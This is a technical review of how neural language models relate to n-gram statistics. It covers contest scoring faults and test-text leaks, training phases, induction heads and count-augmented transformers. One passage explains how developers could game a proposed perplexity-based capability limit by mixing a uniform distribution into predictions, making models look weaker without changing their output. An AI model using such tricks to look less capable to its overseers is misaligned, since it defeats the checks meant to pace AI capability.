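A second scoring fault appeared in April. One group of entrants claimed scores of roughly 0.85 to 1.01 by mixing a network with PPM, the compressor related to Witten–Bell smoothing. PPM predicted bytes and the network predicted tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. If a token of n bytes had probability p, they gave each byte the value p^(1/n). These values still multiply to p, so the network's own score did not change.

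These values are not a valid distribution over bytes, although *Legality clarification*, a question posted to the contest's repository, suggested that they might be. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k gives a small counterexample. Suppose a network gives probability 0.25 to each of two two-byte tokens that begin with "a", and 0.5 to the one-byte token "b". The value for "a" as the first byte is √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and the value for "b" is 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The correct probability of "a" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with it, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

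| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.083 |
| Network and PPM, loss spread evenly over bytes | 1.032 |
| Network and PPM, correct byte probabilities | 1.121 |

The apparent gain came from bytes that the network already predicted well. In one passage, the word "today" with the space before it had a loss of 8.85 nats. Nearly all of that loss belongs to "t", "o" and "d", because the network predicted the space and the "ay" with near certainty. The entrants' method instead divided the loss equally among the six bytes, giving each 1.48 nats. PPM also predicted the space, "a" and "y" well, so it appeared to remove loss that the method had wrongly assigned to them. It appeared to reduce the loss on this token by 3.99 nats, but with correct byte probabilities it increased the loss by 0.17.

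### Leaks of the test text

Other low scores came from programs that had access to the test text. aamodbhatt (2026), in *Record*, reported 0.1181 with a program that scored some early text a second time, after the cache had counted it. The network alone scored about 1.16. An organiser closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens that the program had learned from in the first.

The same leak can happen without n-grams. *Return to the Competition* describes a program that adjusted a few parameters to a stretch of test text and then scored the model on that same stretch, which gave a score of 0.7406. When the program could adjust them only to earlier text, the score was 1.1775, slightly worse than the unadjusted model's 1.1602.

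On 30 April, shortly before the contest closed, several entries scored as low as 1.043, when the record was 1.0576. Many entrants had copied a script that started the training data at document 10,000, although the test set contained documents 0 to 49,999. This put 80% of the test documents in the training data, according to leon2k2k2k's history. Most of the entrants didn't know about the error, and their entries were disqualified.

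This leak lowered the best score by only about 0.015 bits per byte, presumably because a small network cannot memorise much in ten minutes. The hashing fault could lower a score by almost a full bit. The leak was harder to notice, though, because a score of 1.043 was believable.

### Did n-gram blending help?

Paudel and Sheshappanavar later analysed all 2,037 pull requests, the proposed code changes through which people entered the contest. They removed duplicates, entries without a usable score, and 48 entries with scores below 0.9, which they suspected of using leaked test data, leaving 1,430 entries. They identified 84 techniques by keyword search, then compared the mean score of entries that used each technique with the mean of those that did not.

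N-gram backoff had the largest advantage, 0.180 bits per byte across 28 entries, and the cache form had 0.147 across 218. Techniques introduced late look better than they are in this comparison because they usually appear in entries that also contain earlier improvements. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the comparison with only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. Nearly every technique's advantage shrank towards zero or became slightly negative, but n-gram backoff kept an advantage of 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10). They concluded that n-gram blending had improved even competitive entries.

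They caution that the study is observational. Entrants changed several things at once, and OpenAI had verified only 61 of the scores. Every entry in the smaller group scored below 1.10, so the mean was below 1.10 without n-gram backoff and below 1.02 with it. The best verified score is 1.057, so the mean with backoff must depend heavily on unverified scores.

Removing scores below 0.9 does not solve this problem, because it would keep the 0.9642 cache entry and many of the PPM mixtures, whose apparent advantage among competitive entries was about 0.03. We therefore cannot tell from the contest how much a correctly normalised n-gram model adds to a small network. Measuring that would require rerunning the same entries with and without such a model.

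### What loss does not measure

Even a fair comparison of losses measures only how well the models predict text. This limitation became a policy question in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

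Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results such as a correct answer or a working program, so it can improve the model's abilities without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would not prevent these gains in ability.

Loss and ability can also diverge without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues ran the same layers four times in some of their word-piece models. This closed most of the gap in loss to the standard byte models, and at every size tested the word-piece models then did better at answering questions. But on a test of manipulating words and letters, ordinary word-piece models with 3 billion parameters scored 80.8%, while byte models of the same size scored 99.9%. The average loss over all text hides such differences, and it can fall a long way before a particular ability appears. leon2k2k2k's history compares text from the starting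 model, at 1.22, and a model near 1.06. The better model's text was more coherent, but neither model gave 195 when asked for 15 times 13.

A limit on perplexity would also reverse the incentive that led to the inflated scores in Parameter Golf, because companies would benefit from making their models seem worse at prediction. They could easily do this with valid probabilities. For example, a company could mix 80% of its model's prediction with 20% of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. This would raise the loss by up to log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits per token, and perplexity by up to 25%. The ranking of possible next tokens would stay the same, so a model that always picks the most probable one would write the same text as before.

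## Where do neural and n-gram predictions agree and differ?

Average loss measures how good a model's predictions are, but two models with similar losses can be right about different words, so researchers have also compared neural and n-gram predictions word by word. They agree most closely early in the neural network's training. Agreement weakens later, and it weakens more in larger networks.

### N-gram phases in training

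Michaelov and colleagues compared n-gram models of orders 1 to 5 with 1,418 snapshots of neural models, saved at different points in training. The snapshots came from the Pythia family (transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters), two sizes of GPT-2, and 18 smaller models that they trained themselves. These 18 were transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern recurrent design), and all processed the same text in the same order. The researchers computed n-gram scores with stupid backoff, using counts from each network's training data. They then calculated how closely each snapshot's log probabilities correlated with those of each n-gram model on about 78,000 words in web sentences absent from the training data.

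As the neural models trained, the correlation between their predictions and unigram frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with bigrams, trigrams and longer n-grams. The correlations with lower orders fell while the correlation with a higher order rose. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that the bigram and trigram correlations in the Pythia models peaked at around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through their 143,000 training steps. Larger models later moved further from the low-order n-grams than smaller ones did. The models' architecture hardly mattered, as the log probabilities of the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards.

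Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict each network's log probabilities from the word's frequency, its 5-gram score, and its similarity in meaning to its context, and they found three phases.

1. The weight on frequency rises to a peak. At the peak, the three quantities together explain 86% to 98% of the variance in the network's log probabilities.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on the 5-gram score rises.
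3. The weights level off. Even for the largest models, the three quantities still explain at least half of the variance.

Frequency keeps a positive weight to the end, so the networks give common words more probability than their 5-gram scores alone would suggest.

These results don't show that a network calculates n-gram probabilities internally. A network and a table of counts that both predict English well will correlate however they work. Some of the correlation also comes from frequency alone, because a bigram log probability has two parts:

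log P(w | v) = log P(w) + log [P(w | v) / P(w)]

The log probability of a word after v is the sum of the word's log frequency and its pointwise mutual information with v, which measures how much more likely the word becomes after v. Two models' bigram scores would therefore correlate even if the models only assigned similar probabilities to common words like "the" and rare words like "hippopotamus", regardless of context. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tried to recover n-gram statistics from the internal vectors of two models. Unigram log probability was the easiest to recover, and pointwise mutual information was much harder, especially for trigrams. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models all encode word frequencies along a single direction in their internal vectors. In Pythia, this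 encoding was absent at the start of training and appeared within a few thousand steps.

The internal evidence is strongest for unigrams. But frequency can't explain the order of the peaks, because the correlation with unigrams falls while the correlation with 5-grams is still rising.

### Choosing the best rule for each token

Nguyen (2024) asked in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* whether some simple rule based on training counts could reproduce each individual prediction of a transformer. A rule may keep each token of the context, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one token, and then "dog".

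For each token of new text, Nguyen calculated the predictions of all the rules with up to seven tokens of context and selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The selected rule had the same top choice as a 160-million-parameter transformer on 79% of tokens in TinyStories, and the same top choice as a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on 68% of tokens in Wikipedia.

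The method uses the transformer's prediction to select a rule, so it can't forecast that prediction. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations. The match also rises simply because there are more rules to choose from. In the extreme case, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting that token with certainty, would always match the transformer's top choice.

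| Allowed rules, up to seven tokens of context | Number of rules | Match, TinyStories | Match, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longest match found in the training text | 1 | 57% | 44% |
| Best choice of context length | 8 | 65% | 53% |
| Best choice, tokens may be dropped | 128 | 71% | 59% |
| Best choice, with dropping and wildcards | 610 | 79% | 68% |

(Nguyen prints 378 for the last number of rules, which counts only the 377 that reach back exactly seven tokens, plus the one with no context.)

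The first row is the fairest measure of how well an n-gram model predicts a transformer's behaviour, because it uses a rule chosen in advance. The other rows show how much of the behaviour n-gram rules could match if the transformer switched between them in some way that nobody has yet described.

A rule and the transformer can agree on the top choice but differ in the rest of the distribution. Nguyen therefore measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. This share averaged 27% on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia with all 610 rules available, and 47% and 60% with the fixed rule.

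Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders to find out which predictions the rules describe well. When the five agreed, some rule usually came close to their prediction, even if the context was rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all five when they disagreed. The transformers tended to agree on frequent contexts, as expected, but they also agreed on many rare ones, because they relied on a shorter and more common part of the context, much as a backoff model does.

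The distances also support the sequence of phases without relying on correlation. During training, the transformer first moved closer to the rules with short contexts. It later moved away from the best rule with up to four tokens of context, but kept getting closer to the best rule with six or seven.

Training for too long undid some of this learning. Nguyen trained a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters on the stories for ten passes, until its loss on new stories was rising. When it had only the last few tokens as context, its loss also rose on the training stories. The network was apparently memorising long passages and losing some of the short-context statistics it had learned. Nguyen suggests using the rise in short-context training loss as a signal to stop training, since measuring it requires no held-out text.

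### How people complete sentences

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared neural and n-gram predictions with people's. They used an existing collection of 3,085 unfinished English sentences, nearly all seven to ten words long. At least 100 people had typed the next word for each sentence, and the share who gave a particular word is that word's cloze probability. The neural models were Pythia transformers with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 5-gram scores came from stupid backoff with counts from Wikipedia.

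| Rank correlation with | People | Neural models | 5-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural models | 0.375 | | |
| 5-gram scores | 0.177 | 0.483 | |
| Word frequency | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.445 |

The neural predictions therefore resembled the 5-gram scores more than they resembled people's answers. For one of the sentences, "He hated bees and feared encountering a …", a 5-gram model predicts the next word from only "and feared encountering a", which leaves out "bees". People's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five predictions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters included "swarm" and "bee", but also "new". Those of the model with 2.8 billion parameters included "colony" and what were probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp".

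The same shift appeared across the whole collection. The correlation with 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the largest, while the correlation with people's answers generally rose with size. Removing duplicate documents from the training text also lowered the correlation with 5-grams and raised the correlation with people. Even the model that best matched people's answers spread its probability too widely, assigning only about a quarter to a word that three-quarters of people gave.

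The gap between 0.483 and 0.177 probably overstates the difference. With about 100 answers per sentence, the ranks of the rarer answers are noisy, which lowers every correlation with people, while the two models' scores have no such sampling noise. The 5-gram counts came from Wikipedia but the networks were trained on the Pile, so counts from the Pile might have matched the networks even better. The sentences were written for experiments and aren't a sample of ordinary text.

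For reading, however, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* argues that the networks whose predictions most resemble those of n-grams fit eye-tracking data best. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, which may leave time for little beyond local word statistics, whereas someone completing a sentence has time to think about its meaning. For speech, *Back to the Future* (2025) found that a neural model's probabilities fitted the data much better than bigram probabilities. But the bigram model used add-one smoothing, which makes it a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how well a good n-gram model would do.

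### When the source really is an n-gram model

Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so when two models disagree, we can't tell which is closer to them. If we generate artificial text from a known n-gram model, we can measure each model's error directly.

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly if its attention can ignore irrelevant tokens completely. Ordinary attention can't do this because it always gives every token some weight. In one construction, n−1 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each retrieve a different one of the previous n−1 tokens. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a solution.

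In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, count-based models with several smoothing methods, and a neural n-gram model like Bengio and colleagues' 2003 network on strings from randomly generated n-gram sources. The sources were of two main kinds. In the first, each context's next-symbol probabilities were unrelated to those of any other context. In the second, each symbol had a vector of 16 numbers, and a single formula computed the next-symbol probabilities from the vectors of the symbols in the context, so similar contexts gave similar probabilities. The researchers drew 50,000 training strings, averaging about 40 symbols, from each source.

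| Probabilities in the source | n | Symbols | Counting | Transformer | Neural n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Unrelated | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Related | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Related | 4 | 256 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Related | 8 | 256 | 67.6 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Related | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

(Estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best version of each model from the source. Lower is better.)

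When the probabilities are unrelated across contexts, they can only be learned one context at a time, as counting does. With eight symbols there are 8⁵, or 32,768, contexts of five symbols, and the roughly two million training symbols supply about 60 examples of each on average, so counting does well. With 16 symbols there are over a million contexts and about two examples of each, so counting does much worse, though still better than the transformer. A transformer uses the same parameters for every context, which is a handicap when the contexts have nothing in common.

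When the probabilities are related, the transformer's disadvantage nearly disappears, but it beats counting only at n = 8 and n = 12, where most contexts no longer recur. The neural n-gram model does better than the transformer. Like the transformer, it shares parameters, but it receives exactly the n−1 symbols that matter, while the transformer has to learn which ones to use.

English is closer to the second kind of source. The pattern matches the experiments on real text, in which networks restricted to short contexts did no better than good n-gram models given enough training text.

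### Induction heads

The n-gram models discussed so far use fixed counts from the training text. Transformers also learn to count within the text they are processing, using a mechanism called an induction head.

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat . the". In one layer, an attention head copies to each position the token just before it, so the position of "cat" also carries "the". In a later layer, a head at the final "the" attends to positions that carry "the" as their previous token. Here that position is "cat", so the head raises the probability that "cat" comes next. If "the" had occurred several times, the head could average over all the tokens that followed it, which would give the raw-count bigram estimate for the text so far. Goodman built his cache by hand to do much the same job, whereas a transformer develops induction heads like this one during ordinary training. Michaelov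 and colleagues cite evidence that such heads form only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training text.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task that requires this kind of counting. Every training sequence came from a different bigram source, usually with two or three symbols and with transition probabilities drawn at random. Counts from other sequences are useless here. If symbol i has occurred N times with a successor, and j followed it c times, the best prediction with k symbols is

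P(j | i) = (c + 1) / (N + k)

This is add-one smoothing, which does badly on English but is exactly right here because all possible sets of next-symbol probabilities were equally likely beforehand.

Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers that came close to the best possible predictions. The transformers first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the symbol frequencies in the current sequence, and then switched abruptly to bigram counts. Transformers trained on sequences in which the symbol frequencies were no help learned the bigram solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence, apparently because the simpler solution no longer delayed it.

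### Why training pauses at shorter n-grams

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain such delays by examining the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training adjusts parameters according to the gradient, so it slows down where the gradient is close to zero. If p is the true probability of the next token, q is the model's and θ is a parameter, then

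gradient = average over texts of Σ (q − p) × (change in log q per unit change in θ)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The gradient can be zero even if the predictions are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

Suppose x follows "ab" 90% of the time and "cb" 10% of the time, and both contexts are equally common. A model that uses only the last letter predicts x after "b" with probability 0.5, which is 0.4 too low after "ab" and 0.4 too high after "cb". Any parameter change that affects both predictions equally helps one as much as it harms the other. To improve, the model has to distinguish "a" from "c", which requires one part of the network to retrieve the earlier letter and another part to use it. While both parts are inactive, a small change to only one of them has no effect on the predictions.

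Varre and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer that learns n-gram sources from context. For any k below n, they constructed parameter settings that produce the k-gram estimate. They call these settings near-stationary points because the gradient there shrinks towards zero as the sequences get longer and the parameters get larger.

They then trained such a transformer on 32-symbol sequences from trigram sources with a five-symbol alphabet. The loss fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. On one plateau, both first-layer heads retrieved the previous symbol, so the model was making bigram predictions. Near the end of training, one head switched to the symbol two positions back, and the loss dropped again. With 4-gram sources, the losses at the plateaus matched those of the shorter k-gram estimates.

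The theorem explains why training slows down at these solutions, but it doesn't show that training has to pass through them or how long it stays there. It concerns counting within a context, so it doesn't directly cover the phases Michaelov and colleagues found, which involve n-grams of the whole training text. The same reasoning may still apply, because errors can cancel this way in any next-token model. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes an early trigram stage even in transformers trained on a source that isn't an n-gram model, an artificial grammar with nested phrases.

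### What counts still add

A network's n-gram phases end early in training, but the network may still lack many useful counts. Mixing in the ∞-gram lowers the loss of a finished model. COUNT, the table of stupid-backoff scores that Magnusson and colleagues connected to a transformer's input, is in use during training as well. At each position, the program retrieves the eight most frequent next tokens for each of up to six context lengths, and adds the following vector to that of the current token:

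f = (1/J) × Σ S(w | h) × v(w)

where the sum runs over all the retrieved tokens w and their contexts h, J is the number of contexts, S is the stupid-backoff score, and v(w) is the vector that the network's output layer uses for w. In the toy corpus ("the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat ."), the context "the" alone would contribute 2/3 of the vector for "cat" and 1/3 of the vector for "dog".

In this form, later layers can correct the predictions from the counts. Magnusson and colleagues also tried mixing the same counts into the final probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did with the ∞-gram, but the improvement was smaller.

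A plain transformer would need an estimated 46% to 89% more computation to match COUNT's loss, based on curves fitted to the training runs. The absolute gains can be small. On answers to test questions, the largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved by only 0.010 bits per byte.

Many of these counts came from text that the transformers had never processed, so we cannot conclude that the transformers failed to store them. The table covers all of Dolma 3, about six trillion tokens, whereas the largest model trained on at most 51 billion. The main table keeps only contexts that occur at least 265 times, or about once in 23 billion tokens. A context at that threshold would have appeared only about twice in the largest model's training text. Separating the effect of additional text from that of storing counts would require a table built from exactly the text that the transformer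 trained on.

Two further experiments help narrow down the source of the gains. In the first, Magnusson and colleagues took a fully trained model with 1 billion parameters and mixed counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text into its table, with a weight of one quarter. Loss on questions from the same field fell in all three cases, although accuracy improved less consistently. The network's parameters had not changed, so the new counts must have supplied information that neither the parameters nor the old table had provided in usable form.

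The second experiment replaced the 797-gigabyte table with smaller ones that left out more of the rare contexts. With less than a tenth of the storage, the model still did better than a plain transformer. Some of the benefit therefore comes from relatively common contexts, which the transformer had more opportunity to learn. But this model had trained with the full table, so it may have relied on the table for what a plain transformer would have learned.

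Learned n-gram embeddings provide a cleaner test of whether a network has trouble storing local statistics. They add a trainable vector for each bigram or trigram to the network's input, much as COUNT does. There are too many n-grams for each to have its own vector, so hash functions assign several to the same one. (Unlike in Parameter Golf's caches, this sharing can't produce invalid probabilities, because the network's softmax still makes them sum to 1.) The vectors are trained only on the network's own training text, so if they lower the loss, it must be because the additional parameters help the network learn that text better, not because it has seen more text.

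Magnusson and colleagues tested a version with bigrams and trigrams, which sometimes matched COUNT but needed more learned parameters. For a given total of learned parameters, COUNT usually had the lowest loss. That comparison favours COUNT in one respect, because the total excludes its table, which draws on far more text. These models had at most about a billion parameters and trained on no more than 40 tokens per parameter. A larger network trained on the whole collection could learn more of the counts itself, so the savings might be smaller.
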